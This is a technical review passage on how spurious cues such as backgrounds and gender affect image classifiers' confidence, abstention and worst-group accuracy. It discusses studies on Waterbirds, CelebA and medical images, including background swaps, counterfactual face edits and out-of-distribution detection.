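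Chance strongly affects results for so few pictures. Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 3.7 points for a CelebA worst-group accuracy of 47.8%, which implies about 180 test pictures of blond men. If a classifier answered only a fifth of them, the standard deviation would be about 8 points. A steady fall over many thresholds is more convincing than any single point on the curve. The points aren't independent, though, because each threshold keeps a subset of the same answers.

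Results on chest X-rays were mixed, as on Waterbirds. The task was to detect fluid around the lung, and the spurious cue was a support device, because doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube. Jones and colleagues selected the training images so that the device and the diagnosis were both present or both absent in 90% of them. The worst group was patients with fluid but no device, who may be untreated and so most in need of a correct answer. For these patients, abstaining on uncertain X-rays didn't reliably make the remaining answers more accurate.

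### Why accuracy without abstention matters

Raising the threshold slightly removes some right answers and some wrong ones. Accuracy rises if the removed share of the remaining wrong answers is larger than the removed share of the remaining right ones. If $f$ is the density of the signed margins and $F(x)$ is the fraction of pictures with a margin below $x$, the condition at threshold $\tau$ is

$$\frac{f(-\tau)}{F(-\tau)} \geq \frac{f(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)}$$

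The left side is the rate at which wrong answers disappear, and the right side is the rate for right answers.

Jones and colleagues prove a theorem about symmetric distributions that are left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of $F$ is concave to the left of the mean. Each further step into the left tail of such a distribution removes a larger share of the remaining probability. Normal and uniform distributions have this property, as does an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread.

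If a symmetric group has an accuracy above 50%, its mean margin is positive, so the cut-off for wrong answers, −τ, is farther from the mean than the cut-off for right answers, τ. Tails thin out faster the farther they are from the mean, so as τ increases, the wrong answers disappear faster and accuracy rises. If accuracy starts below 50%, the mean is negative, the right answers are in the more distant tail, and accuracy falls. The most confident answers in a minority group can therefore be the least accurate, as in the worked example with a strong cue.

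Symmetry alone isn't enough. Suppose 90% of a group's pictures have a signed margin of about 1, while 5% are at −9 and 5% at 11. The distribution is symmetric around 1, and accuracy is 95% before any pictures are removed. A threshold of 2 removes the large cluster and leaves equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so accuracy falls to 50%. The theorem's assumptions exclude isolated clusters of very confident mistakes like this one.

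The theorem fits CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy started below 50%. It doesn't cover Waterbirds, where accuracy started above 50% but the margins had a longer tail of mistakes. Jones and colleagues leave open what produces a rise followed by a fall. The difference between the two datasets may depend more on these starting accuracies than on whether the images show birds or faces. A Waterbirds network trained for only one pass, with a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, should behave like the CelebA network if its margins are roughly symmetric.

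Jones and colleagues also prove that stretching or compressing the margins doesn't change the accuracy-coverage curve if it preserves their order and treats positive and negative values alike. Temperature scaling meets both conditions when there are two classes, so it can't solve the problem.

### Spreading abstentions evenly

Even where abstaining helps the worst group, it may help the other groups more. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical rule that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but chooses them at random, so all groups keep the same share of their right answers and the same share of their wrong ones.

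Suppose a classifier gets 60 pictures right and 40 wrong in the worst group, and 855 right and 45 wrong elsewhere. It abstains below a confidence threshold that keeps 80% of all the right answers and 40% of all the wrong ones, which raises overall accuracy from 91.5% to 95.6%. If the threshold kept those same percentages in every group, the worst group would have 48 right and 16 wrong answers left, and its accuracy would rise from 60% to 75%. If it instead kept 36 right and 24 wrong answers there, the group's accuracy would stay at 60%.

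On all five datasets, the real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group than the even rule. They were further behind a second hypothetical rule, the "Robin Hood" reference, which uses the same totals to make the groups as equal as possible. In the example, this second rule could raise worst-group accuracy to about 95%. Neither rule can be used in practice because both need the correct labels. Sahoo and colleagues apply the even rule to models that match images to captions.

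Jones and colleagues also prove that the even rule is hard to match at every threshold when the worst group's accuracy starts above 50%. A threshold first removes answers with a probability close to 50%, so to match the rule, the share of such answers in the worst group must be at least as many times the share in the other groups as its error rate is times theirs. With error rates of 40% and 3%, that is more than 13 times.

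### A different score and a different kind of training

Softmax probability might be a particularly poor measure of confidence, so Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with Monte Carlo dropout, running the network ten times with a random tenth of its internal values switched off each time. The confidence score is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability across the runs. It measures how stable the probability is rather than how high, so a steady 60% can score higher than a probability that varies between 80% and 99%.

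Worst-group accuracy again tended to fall on CelebA as coverage fell, and the drop on Waterbirds was more pronounced than with softmax. A network can therefore be both stable and confident when it is wrong about an image from a minority group.

Changing the training had a much larger effect. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted for large networks, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. It does this by giving more weight during training to groups that currently have high losses. It requires a group label for each training picture, but not for new pictures.

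With the usual weight penalty, group DRO reached only 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, because the network already fitted every training group almost perfectly, which left the method little to correct. With stronger penalties and tuned settings, worst-group accuracy rose to 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, and average accuracy was 93.5% and 92.9%, respectively.

When Jones and colleagues applied thresholds to classifiers trained in this way, worst-group accuracy rose as coverage fell, at about the same rate as under the even rule, though a small gap remained on Waterbirds. The distribution of the worst group's signed margins also looked much more like the overall distribution. The test photographs were the same, so they can't be the only cause of the ordinary classifiers' confident mistakes.

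This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cue. The group DRO networks were also trained with a stronger weight penalty than the ordinary networks, 10,000 times as strong on Waterbirds and 1,000 times as strong on CelebA. A stronger penalty can shrink the logits and so reduce confidence by itself. The table above includes a control for accuracy. With ordinary training and a strong penalty, worst-group accuracy was only 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the improvement in accuracy. A similar control for confidence would compare the margins of ordinary and group DRO classifiers trained with the same penalty.

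### Calibration within a group

The threshold results for CelebA put a lower limit on how overconfident the classifier was in its worst group. Accuracy in that group started below 50% and fell as the threshold rose. Answers with a score of at least 1 had confidence of at least 88% but accuracy below 50%, a gap of more than 38 points. Above a score of 2, the gap was more than 48 points.

Such a gap barely affects the overall calibration error. Suppose a classifier were 100% confident about every blond man but right about only 41.1% of them. In a dataset with the same group proportions as the training set, this group would add at most 0.005 to the overall error. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), which includes CelebA's blond-hair task in its experiments, addresses this by reporting the largest calibration error of any subgroup.

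Recent studies of other data have found similar differences between groups despite good overall figures. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), an ordinary classifier of online comments had an overall calibration error of only 0.013, but its error rate on comments in the "white" identity subgroup was about four times the rate on the rest. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found that the calibration errors of clinical classifiers were concentrated in the rarer class. Giving that class more weight in training reduced its error but increased the other class's. These studies compare text subgroups and diagnoses, so they are only indirect evidence about visual cues.

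Overconfidence about blond men isn't necessarily a calibration fault, because the label is part of the group's definition. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier predicts "not blond" with 63% confidence for each of 100 men whose hair is ambiguous. It is right for 63 of them and wrong for the 37 who are blond, so it looks overconfident if we consider only those 37. The same is true of any classifier that is sometimes unsure, if we select the cases in which the less likely label was true.

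A fairer test of calibration would group pictures by the cue alone, such as all men or all birds on water. Calibration can still fail when the mix of labels changes, and *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) explains that the error differs between groups if their label mixes change differently. For example, if half the men in a new collection were blond, compared with 2% in CelebA, a classifier calibrated on CelebA would overestimate the log-odds of "not blond" by 3.88 for every man.

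### Uncertain pictures in the minority groups

Classifiers are unsure about some minority pictures. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) looked at pictures with middling logits. They trained a small network to recognise squares, ovals and hearts in pictures where squares were usually on the left. The six pictures with the highest "square" logits all showed large squares and didn't reveal the effect of position. Of six pictures sampled with a "square" logit close to zero, three showed other shapes on the left and two showed squares elsewhere.

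This is what we would expect if the network adds the evidence from shape and position, because the two partly cancel when they conflict. O'Mahony and colleagues applied the same idea to CelebA and Waterbirds, retraining networks on pictures with middling logits to make the networks rely less on the cue. Some mislabelled pictures also have middling logits, so a middling logit doesn't prove that there is a conflict.

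Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, emphasise the confident mistakes instead. They study active learning, which selects the pictures a classifier is least confident about and has them labelled. In their simulation with two features, one defined the label and the other usually agreed with it. The fitted boundary between the classes was tilted, which left a large region where the classifier was wrong but confident, because the points there lay far from the boundary. Active learning would never select those points, so it would not collect the examples that could correct the classifier.

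The two findings are compatible. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues prove that a linear classifier on normally distributed data is more uncertain on average about examples that break the correlation, although it gives confident wrong answers on some of them. They therefore rank whole sources of pictures, such as cameras or regions, by average uncertainty. Lower average confidence on minority pictures is also evidence that confidence doesn't depend on the cue alone, since the cue is just as strong when it conflicts with the object.

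### Other differences between the groups

Blond men and blond women differ in more than gender. Le and colleagues examined the features of a network trained to recognise blond hair and found that pictures also clustered by age and by whether the person had a beard. They list heavy make-up, lipstick and pale skin as further possible spurious cues. Blond men in the dataset may also have shorter hair or be lit differently, which would give the classifier less evidence of hair colour. It could then misclassify them more often even if it ignored gender.

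Sagawa and colleagues showed how closely these attributes are linked by replacing gender with lipstick in the group labels for group DRO and adding four other attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used gender and 37.8% under ordinary training. Group comparisons therefore can't establish which of the linked attributes the classifier responds to.

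Comparing blond men with non-blond men keeps gender the same but changes the label, and only 15% of the training pictures show blond hair. Among men in the training data, the log-odds of "not blond" are 3.88. The overall rarity of blond hair accounts for 1.74 of this, and gender accounts for the rest. Part of the classifier's confidence when it mislabels a blond man may therefore be unrelated to gender.

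Waterbirds has fewer of these problems, because its makers chose the backgrounds, but its groups still contain different birds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in the minority groups, and most of the training methods it compared lost worst-group accuracy, one of them by about 34.7%. *SpurLens* (2025) adds that models may make mistakes because the pasted pictures look artificial. Pictures in which the bird matches the background are pasted too, so artificiality would explain a difference between groups only if a woodpecker on a lake looks more artificial than one in a forest.

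Wrong labels are a particular problem for studies of confident mistakes. If a photograph of a landbird is labelled "waterbird", a classifier that confidently recognises the landbird gets a large negative margin. Jones and colleagues saw this in their language dataset, where accuracy dropped in two groups at very low coverage. They found wrong labels on 17 of the 20 most confident examples from those groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation* also tested a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. The CelebA test set has only about 180 blond men, so a few wrong labels could noticeably lower accuracy at the highest thresholds.

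## Changing only the cue: paired bird backgrounds and edited faces

An experimenter can separate the effect of a cue from other differences between groups by showing the classifier the same object twice and changing only the cue. Several studies have done this with birds pasted onto different backgrounds and with edited faces, and most recorded a score as well as the chosen class.

### One bird on several backgrounds

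In a paired experiment, the bird's pixels, position and size stay the same, so a clearer view of the bird can't explain a difference in score. The experimenter has to follow the score of one fixed class, because the top class may change. Suppose a woodpecker gets logits of 5 for "landbird" and 2 for "waterbird" in front of a forest, and 2 and 5 in front of a lake. The top logit is 3 higher than the other in both images, so the confidence is 95% in both. But the "landbird" logit minus the "waterbird" logit falls from 3 to −3.

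A swap also changes more than the type of background. Two forests differ in brightness, clutter and how clearly a pasted bird stands out. Suppose the woodpecker's gap for "landbird" is 3 in front of one forest, 2 in front of another and 0.5 over a lake. Moving the bird from the first forest to the lake lowers the gap by 2.5, but moving it from the first forest to the second lowers the gap by 1, even though both backgrounds are forests. Someone who tried only the lake would attribute the whole 2.5 to water. A paired experiment therefore needs a control swap between two scenes of the same type.

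### Changing the type of scene

Sahoo and colleagues ran this experiment on 23,176 composites, four for each of the 5,794 birds in the Waterbirds test set. They used three models that match pictures to captions: SigLIP and two versions of CLIP, one from OpenAI and one trained on the LAION collection of captioned pictures. They didn't train the models any further, so any link between birds and backgrounds came from the models' original training data, not from the Waterbirds training set. The experiment doesn't show how reliable a cue the background was in that original data.

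These models classify a picture by comparing its features with those of a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird". The logit is their similarity multiplied by about 100, so a similarity difference of 0.01 makes a logit gap of about 1. In the main version, the researchers used the names of 200 bird species and pooled the logits into two classes. Accuracy was 84.5% for OpenAI's CLIP, 86.7% for LAION's and 93.8% for SigLIP. With only the words "waterbird" and "landbird", accuracy was 70.6%, 61.6% and 81.4%.

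The table shows how much the logit gap changed when the background type changed, relative to when the scene changed within the same background type. The last column reverses this comparison.

| Model, with species names | Change of type ÷ same-type change | 95% interval | Same-type change as a share of change of type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 1.67 | 1.63–1.72 | 60% |
| LAION CLIP | 1.56 | 1.52–1.60 | 64% |
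| SigLIP | 1.39 | 1.35–1.43 | 72% |

All three ratios are clearly above 1, so the type of background affects the gap. Sahoo and colleagues set a stricter test, which required the lower end of the interval to reach 1.5. Of the six combinations of model and wording, only SigLIP with species names failed it. As expected, accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons when birds moved from a mismatched background to a matching one, and fell in all 12 when they moved the other way.

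The last column shows that replacing one lake with another moved the gap 60% to 72% as much as replacing the lake with a forest. In an experiment without this control, much of the movement could therefore come from details of the particular scene or from how well the pasted bird fits into it. Sahoo and colleagues say that scene variation and compositing artefacts limit any causal conclusion.

Subtracting the last column from 100% does not give the effect of type, though, because the averages ignore direction. For example, if same-type swaps change the gap by +2 or −2 equally often, the average size of the change is 2. If changing the type adds 1 to every change, the results are +3 and −1, and the average size is still 2. The ratio would be 1 despite a real effect. If the changes are normally distributed and type affects every bird equally, the three ratios correspond to effects of about 1.2,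 1.1 and 0.9 standard deviations of the same-type changes. About 11%, 13% and 18% of type-changing swaps would then move the gap in the unexpected direction.

A ratio also doesn't measure how far confidence moves. It is 1.67 whether the two changes are 0.1 and 0.167 or 3 and 5. If the gap starts at 4, a fall of 0.167 lowers a two-class confidence from 98.2% to 97.9%, while a fall of 5 reverses the answer and gives the other class 73%. The experiment also can't show whether the bird or the background affects the gap more, because the bird never changes within a set of composites.

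### The average and the difference of two logits

Sahoo and colleagues also asked which part of a model's output responds to the background. They split the two highest logits, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, into an average and a difference:

$$\mu = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{2}, \qquad \delta = \ell_1 - \ell_2$$

The logit gap $\delta$ is the difference between the two logits. The highest logit equals $\mu + \delta/2$, so it depends on both the average $\mu$ and the gap. Logits of 24 and 20, for example, have an average of 22 and a gap of 4. If a new scene raises both logits by 2, the average rises to 24, but the gap and the two-class softmax probabilities stay the same. If the logits become 23 and 21 instead, the average stays at 22, but the gap shrinks to 2 and the confidence falls.

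Across the six combinations of model and wording, switching the background between land and water moved the difference 1.39 to 1.93 times as much as switching to another background of the same type, but moved the average only 1.04 to 1.09 times as much. Land and water therefore mainly affect the difference, which determines softmax confidence. After the researchers adjusted for how much each quantity normally varies between pictures, the difference still responded more in every combination except SigLIP with species names, where the average responded very slightly more.

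The logit gap also tends to be larger when bird and background match. With species names, a test picture with a matching background has a larger gap than one without 69% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. Chance would give 50%, and the same comparison using the highest logit gives 58% to 61%. The gap still gives 67% to 72% among correctly classified pictures, so errors don't explain the difference. This fits a score that adds evidence from both bird and background, rather than one that follows the background alone.

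### Which birds get an answer

The difference between matching and mismatched pictures matters when a classifier abstains below a threshold. Sahoo and colleagues set thresholds intended to answer 80% of pictures, then measured the coverage gap, which is the overall coverage minus that of the group with the fewest answers. When LAION's CLIP used the logit gap as its score, it answered 81.9% of all pictures but only 59.9% of one group. Using the highest logit as the score made coverage more even but let through more mistakes:

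| Model | Coverage gap, using logit gap | Coverage gap, using highest logit | Error rate, using logit gap | Error rate, using highest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 points | 4.2 points | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| LAION CLIP | 22.0 points | 4.0 points | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| SigLIP | 15.6 points | 6.2 points | 1.5% | 3.0% |

Adding random noise to a score would also even out coverage, because it makes abstention more arbitrary. The researchers therefore compared the highest logit with versions of the logit gap that had different amounts of noise added. At the same coverage gap, the highest logit's error rate was 2.1 to 3.3 points lower than the noisy score's, so its more even coverage did not come only from more arbitrary abstention.

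The weaker classifiers, which used only the words "waterbird" and "landbird", also reproduced the pattern that Jones and colleagues found on CelebA. In their worst group, all three were wrong on more than half of the answers they gave. As the target coverage fell from 90% to 70%, the worst-group error rate rose from 57.2% to 60.8% for OpenAI's CLIP, from 73.0% to 78.6% for LAION's and from 51.2% to 52.7% for SigLIP. With species names, the worst-group error rates of all three started below 50% and fell as the target coverage was lowered.

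The advantage of the highest logit didn't carry over to NICO++, which has photographs of 60 categories in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. There it changed the coverage gap by +0.3, −2.6 and −4.3 points for the three models, but raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For OpenAI's CLIP, a noisy logit gap did at least as well on both coverage and overall error. On this dataset, the average was slightly more informative about the context than the difference, although the evidence was clear only for LAION's CLIP. One possible reason is that dim light makes many objects harder to recognise without favouring a particular wrong class the way water favours "waterbird".

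Higher accuracy didn't reliably make coverage more even either. A larger version of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.5% to 95.0% but widened the coverage gap from 13.3 to 31.8 points. A larger LAION model raised accuracy from 86.7% to 93.4% and narrowed the gap from 22.0 to 9.1 points. The study's two datasets and handful of models are too few to explain the difference. The researchers disclose that they ran the Waterbirds test set once to check their software before finalizing their method, but they say they changed no settings as a result.

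### Undoing a background inside the network

Wang and Lu also paired each Waterbirds picture with a copy that had the same bird on the other type of background, but they used networks trained on the dataset. As described earlier, they copied background features from the second picture into the network's run on the first, one layer at a time. To measure how much of the background's effect this undid, they calculated

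$$W = \frac{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{replaced}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{swapped}}}$$

where each $z$ is the logit of the class predicted for the original picture. Suppose the logit for "waterbird" is 6 over a lake and 3 in front of a forest. If replacing the background features at an early layer lowers it to 3.3, $W$ is 0.9. If the same operation at a late layer lowers it only to 5.7, $W$ is 0.1.

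An effect counts as locked in from the first of three successive layers where $W$ is 0.2 or less. The effect locked in for 90.8% of the retained pairs in a ResNet-50 and 93.1% in a vision transformer, typically about 60% of the way through the network. Replacing features in unrelated regions didn't produce the same pattern. Enlarging the replaced region delayed the lock-in but didn't prevent it.

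At a ResNet-50's last layer, where each logit is an average over positions, $W$ is exactly the share of the effect that comes from the background cells. If $W$ were 0.2, the remaining cells, which are mostly bird, would account for 80% of the background's effect. That would be surprising, since the method counts a cell as background if as little as a quarter of it lies outside the bird.

These percentages cover only pairs in which the predicted class's logit fell by at least 0.5, Wang and Lu's cut-off. This favors pairs in which the network's answer agreed with the original background. If a network correctly labels a landbird over water, moving the bird to land will usually raise the "landbird" logit, so the pair is excluded. If the network wrongly labels it "waterbird", the move lowers that logit, so the pair is more likely to be included. The cut-off also doesn't account for how much the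 logit would change if one lake were swapped for another.

Replacing a same-class background with a random-class one on ImageNet-9 removes a helpful background. The Waterbirds swap also adds a background that favours the other class, so the same fall in a logit can have different causes on the two datasets.

Wang and Lu also trained a module to rebuild the background features before the lock-in. Averaged over the two networks, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 75.8% to 93.8%. They also measured the remaining distance from the swapped picture's softmax probabilities as a fraction of the original distance, which was 0.14 with the module. An unmodified network should score almost exactly 1, but they list 0.89, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

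### Editing one attribute of a face

An experimenter can cut the background out of a photo but can't cut the gender or age out of a face, so studies of faces use generative models, which produce a picture from a list of numbers called a code. The experimenter alters the face by changing the code in small steps and records the classifier's output at each step.

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, tested a classifier that detects smiles in CelebA photographs. Their generator was a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to make faces that another can't distinguish from real photographs. For each attribute, such as heavy make-up, they collected the codes of 800 faces with it and 800 without it. They fitted a boundary between the two sets and moved other codes directly across it. If $G$ turns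 a code $z$ into a face, $d$ is the edit and $f$ is the smile score between 0 and 1, the effect is the average change

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))\right]$$

The score responded to several attributes, even in examples where the mouth looked almost the same. It changed roughly in proportion to the size of the edit, and more for faces whose score started between 0.3 and 0.7. We would expect this second finding if the attribute adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so it doesn't show that the classifier relies more on the attribute for those faces.

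Denton and colleagues chose not to edit gender, because CelebA's label treats it as binary and the edits would reproduce a narrow set of stereotypes. Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, edited it in photographs they had found by searching for 129 job titles. They made seven versions of each face, from strongly feminine (−2) through neutral (0) to strongly masculine (2), and sent the pictures to image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. The edits left the clothes, tools and room unchanged, and with them most of the evidence about the person's job.

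They counted how often a service returned each label, divided that count by the label's frequency for the neutral face, and fitted a line. The slopes are therefore based on how often a label appeared, not on its predicted probability. According to a footnote, using the services' confidence scores instead made little difference.

| Service | Label | Slope towards masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Nurse | −0.073 |
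| IBM | Nurse | −0.046 |
| Amazon | Nurse | −0.031 |
| Clarifai | Scientist | +0.070 |
| IBM | Scientist | +0.254 |

On the fitted line, moving from −1 to 1 raises the frequency of IBM's "scientist" label from 75% to 125% of its neutral level and lowers that of Google's "nurse" label from 107% to 93%. These labels aren't typical, because the published lists include only labels with clear slopes steeper than 0.03 in either direction. The edits between −2 and −1 and between 1 and 2 went beyond the range in the generator's training data. Editing race generally had less effect.

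In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) change a picture's code in whichever direction most lowers the classifier's output, rather than editing a named attribute. They stop when the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise. They then give the edited picture to a second classifier, which detects a possible cue, and divide the change in its output by the change in the first classifier's output. If the output for "waterbird" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the output for "water" falls from 0.80 to 0.59, the relative change is 0.35.

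On Waterbirds, the average relative change was 0.35 for an ordinary classifier and 0.25 for one trained with group DRO. For blond hair in CelebA, the relative change with a "male" classifier was −0.052 under ordinary training and 0.025 under group DRO. Editing a face until "blond" fell by 0.6 therefore raised the "male" output by only about 0.03 for the ordinary classifier. Gender could still have a substantial influence on that classifier, because the edit lowers the "blond" score in the most effective way, which may be to darken the hair and leave the rest of the face almost unchanged.

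### Edits that change more than the named attribute

A change in score is evidence about make-up only if the edit changes nothing else that affects the score. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that moving along the make-up direction sometimes also changed the hair or added or removed a beard, because these attributes are correlated with make-up in CelebA and the generator had learned the correlation. They suggest asking people what differences they see in each pair of faces, but they relied on their own inspection to check that the smiles stayed the same.

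Joo and Kärkkäinen reduced the problem by keeping only the changes to facial skin and holding attributes such as age and smiling constant, so hair and background can't explain their slopes. But skin still includes make-up and stubble, so the slopes measure the combined effect of several facial cues. They may also understate the effect of gender, since the hair never changed.

To test their method, Cohen and colleagues biased a smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrow classifier to its output. In their example, the relative change with the eyebrow classifier rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the edited face had visibly different eyebrows. So the method can find a cue when the generator can change it, but their generator had difficulty altering birds. The second classifier can also rely on shortcuts. They trained the water and land classifiers on Waterbirds pictures, where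 the bird is a good clue to the background, so part of the relative change of 0.25 under group DRO may come from a "water" classifier that responds to the bird.

Generated faces can also look artificial, which might affect the score regardless of the edit. Cohen and colleagues control for this by comparing the edited picture with an unedited one from the same generator, and Joo and Kärkkäinen by using the generated neutral face as their baseline. A control closer to swapping one lake background for another would be an equally large edit to something irrelevant to the label.

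Newer editing tools often use diffusion models, which create a picture by removing noise step by step. Wang and Lu used one to prepare backgrounds for a dataset of dogs, and checked the results for side effects. The model painted over the dog in a donor picture three times, and they kept the version in which a detector picked up the least trace of an animal. They then copied the original dog onto that background without regenerating it. They rejected pairs in which a separate network measured too large a difference between the dogs, and inspected 100 pairs from each dataset and editing method by eye. If more than 5% of those failed, they revised the procedure. Such checks work well when the object can be outlined and separated from the cue, but a person's apparent gender can't be separated from the face this way.

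### A background that made classifiers less sure

A small experiment on skin lesions gave a different result from most background swaps. In *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trained classifiers on pictures from many hospitals. The classifiers were least accurate and least certain on pictures from one hospital, which had a white background where the other sources used black. The researchers replaced the white with black in 16 of these pictures and measured the change in entropy, which is zero when one class gets all the probability and highest when all classes get equal shares.

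Replacing the original background made most of the classifiers more confident, although the lesion was the same. For the choice between malignant and non-malignant, entropy fell for all five methods of estimating uncertainty, by between 15% and 77%. For the choice among five diagnoses, it fell for four methods and rose by 14% for the fifth, an ensemble that averages several separately trained networks.

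An unfamiliar background may weaken the evidence for every class instead of favouring one. The white background could also have raised entropy by favouring one class while the lesion favoured another. We can't distinguish these explanations from entropy alone, because it doesn't show which class gained probability. Koole and colleagues also point out that the edit changed the lighting and contrast around the lesion. They don't report the effect on accuracy because one changed answer would move it by about 6 points, so we don't know whether the added confidence was justified.

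The researchers noticed a possible cue with the opposite effect in the same collection. Almost all the non-malignant pictures with very low entropy contained a measurement marker a clinician had placed beside the lesion. The classifiers may have learned to treat the marker as a sign that a lesion is harmless, although clinicians use it on lesions they think are worth measuring. The researchers didn't test this by removing the markers from those pictures.

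## Images that show the cue without the object

Showing a classifier only the cue rules out the object as a source of its confidence. The edited pictures described so far still contained the bird, face or lesion, which could have contributed to the confidence.

Images that show a cue without the object are the clearest test of whether the cue can produce high confidence by itself, but they can't measure how much the cue matters when an object is present. The images must also contain no trace of the object. The background-only versions of ImageNet-9 still reveal the object's size or outline, and a close-up of elephant skin shows part of an elephant. Photographs of scenes without the object avoid this problem.

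### Empty landscapes and bald men

Ming, Yin and Li ran such a test in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained ResNet-18 networks, which are smaller than ResNet-50, on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 70% or 90% of the pictures. They then showed the networks land and water scenes from Places, the photograph collection used for the Waterbirds backgrounds.

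They also trained networks to distinguish grey hair from other hair in CelebA. In the training pictures, 82.9% of the people with grey hair were men and 82.9% of the others were women. The test pictures showed bald men, who have the cue (being male) but no hair to classify.

On average, the networks labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird", 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird" and 86.5% of the bald men "grey hair". The labels mostly followed the cue. But a two-class network has to choose one of its classes, so it would label 100% of the water scenes "waterbird" even if it scored that class only slightly higher than "landbird" on each one.

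The images of bald men are a less clean test than the empty scenes, because these men are probably older on average than the other men in the collection. The networks may have responded to wrinkles or a grey beard rather than to gender.

### How many cue-only pictures pass as normal

Ming and colleagues also measured the networks' scores. They treated the problem as out-of-distribution detection, which means flagging pictures that belong to none of the classifier's classes. A detector accepts a picture as normal if its score is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of normal test pictures, then measured the false-positive rate, which is the share of the other pictures it also accepted. A perfect detector would have a rate of 0%, and random scores would give 95%.

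Their main score was the energy score, which combines all the logits:

$$E = \ln\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

Raising all the logits by the same amount raises the energy score but leaves confidence unchanged. Logits of 8 and 5 give the same 95% confidence as logits of 3 and 0, but the energy score is 8.05 for the first pair and 3.05 for the second.

The table shows false-positive rates for the Waterbirds networks, with the standard deviation over four training runs for the empty scenes. For the unrelated pictures, I averaged the rates from three collections, two of varied scenes and one of photographed digits.

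| Background matches bird | Empty land and water scenes | Unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% ± 12.4 | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% ± 13.1 | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% ± 12.5 | 51.3% |

At a match rate of 50%, the background carries no information about the label, yet about 60% of the empty scenes passed as normal. Reliance on the correlation can't explain this. A more likely reason is that the scenes resembled the backgrounds in the training pictures.

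The increase from 59.9% to 74.4% is also uncertain. The runs were few and varied widely, so the 14.5-point difference has a standard error of about 9 points. The rate for unrelated pictures rose more, so the correlation seems to have made the networks worse at flagging unfamiliar pictures in general.

### What a flat rate can hide

The rate for empty scenes hardly changed between match rates of 70% and 90%, although the background predicted the label much better at 90%. The threshold depends on the scores of the normal pictures, which also change, so the steady rate doesn't establish that the background's reliability stopped mattering.

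Suppose the detector's score is the confidence of the earlier classifier, which adds log-odds and reads the bird correctly 80% of the time. If the background is uninformative, every bird picture gets 80% and an empty lake gets 50%, so the detector rejects the lake. At a match rate of 70%, the lake gets 70%, while pictures in which the two readings conflict get only 63%. These conflicts make up 38% of normal pictures, so a threshold that accepts 95% of normal pictures must accept them, and therefore the lake too. At a match rate of 90%, the lake gets 90% and the conflicts get 69%, so the lake still passes.

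The false-positive rate in this example goes from 0% to 100% and stays there, while confidence on the lake rises from 50% to 70% to 90%. Confidence can therefore rise while the rate stays flat. The example can't reproduce a rate of 60% with an uninformative background, so that part of the result needs another explanation, such as familiarity.

On CelebA, the false-positive rate for bald men was 70.2% when the training data had a match rate of 70%, and 71.3% when the match rate was about 80%. At the higher match rate, the false-positive rate for unrelated pictures was 13.9%. A photograph of a bald man resembles the training pictures in almost everything except the hair, so the gap between 71.3% and 13.9% doesn't isolate the effect of gender. Pictures of women with their hair covered would have been a useful control.

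An experiment with handwritten digits gives clearer evidence that a cue's reliability matters. The researchers trained networks to tell 0 from 1 on coloured backgrounds, with each digit paired with two of the four colours. They then tested the networks on other digits against the same colours. As the share of training digits on their paired colours rose from 50% to 70% to 90%, the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 13.5% to 30.5%. The test images do contain an object, and some digits may resemble a 0 or a 1, but the digits had the same shapes in all three settings.

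Training methods meant to reduce reliance on the cue barely helped. Group DRO lowered the false-positive rate from 74.2% to 70.8% on Waterbirds and from 71.3% to 68.8% on CelebA, but both drops were within the variation between runs. Ming and colleagues report only average accuracy for these networks, so we can't tell whether group DRO made them rely less on the cue in ordinary pictures.

### Confidence compared with other scores

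Softmax probability gave nearly the same result as energy on Waterbirds. At a match rate of 70%, 74.7% of the empty scenes had a confidence above the threshold. Most scenes were therefore classified about as confidently as normal pictures, but the researchers don't report the threshold, so we don't know whether that confidence was 60% or 99%.

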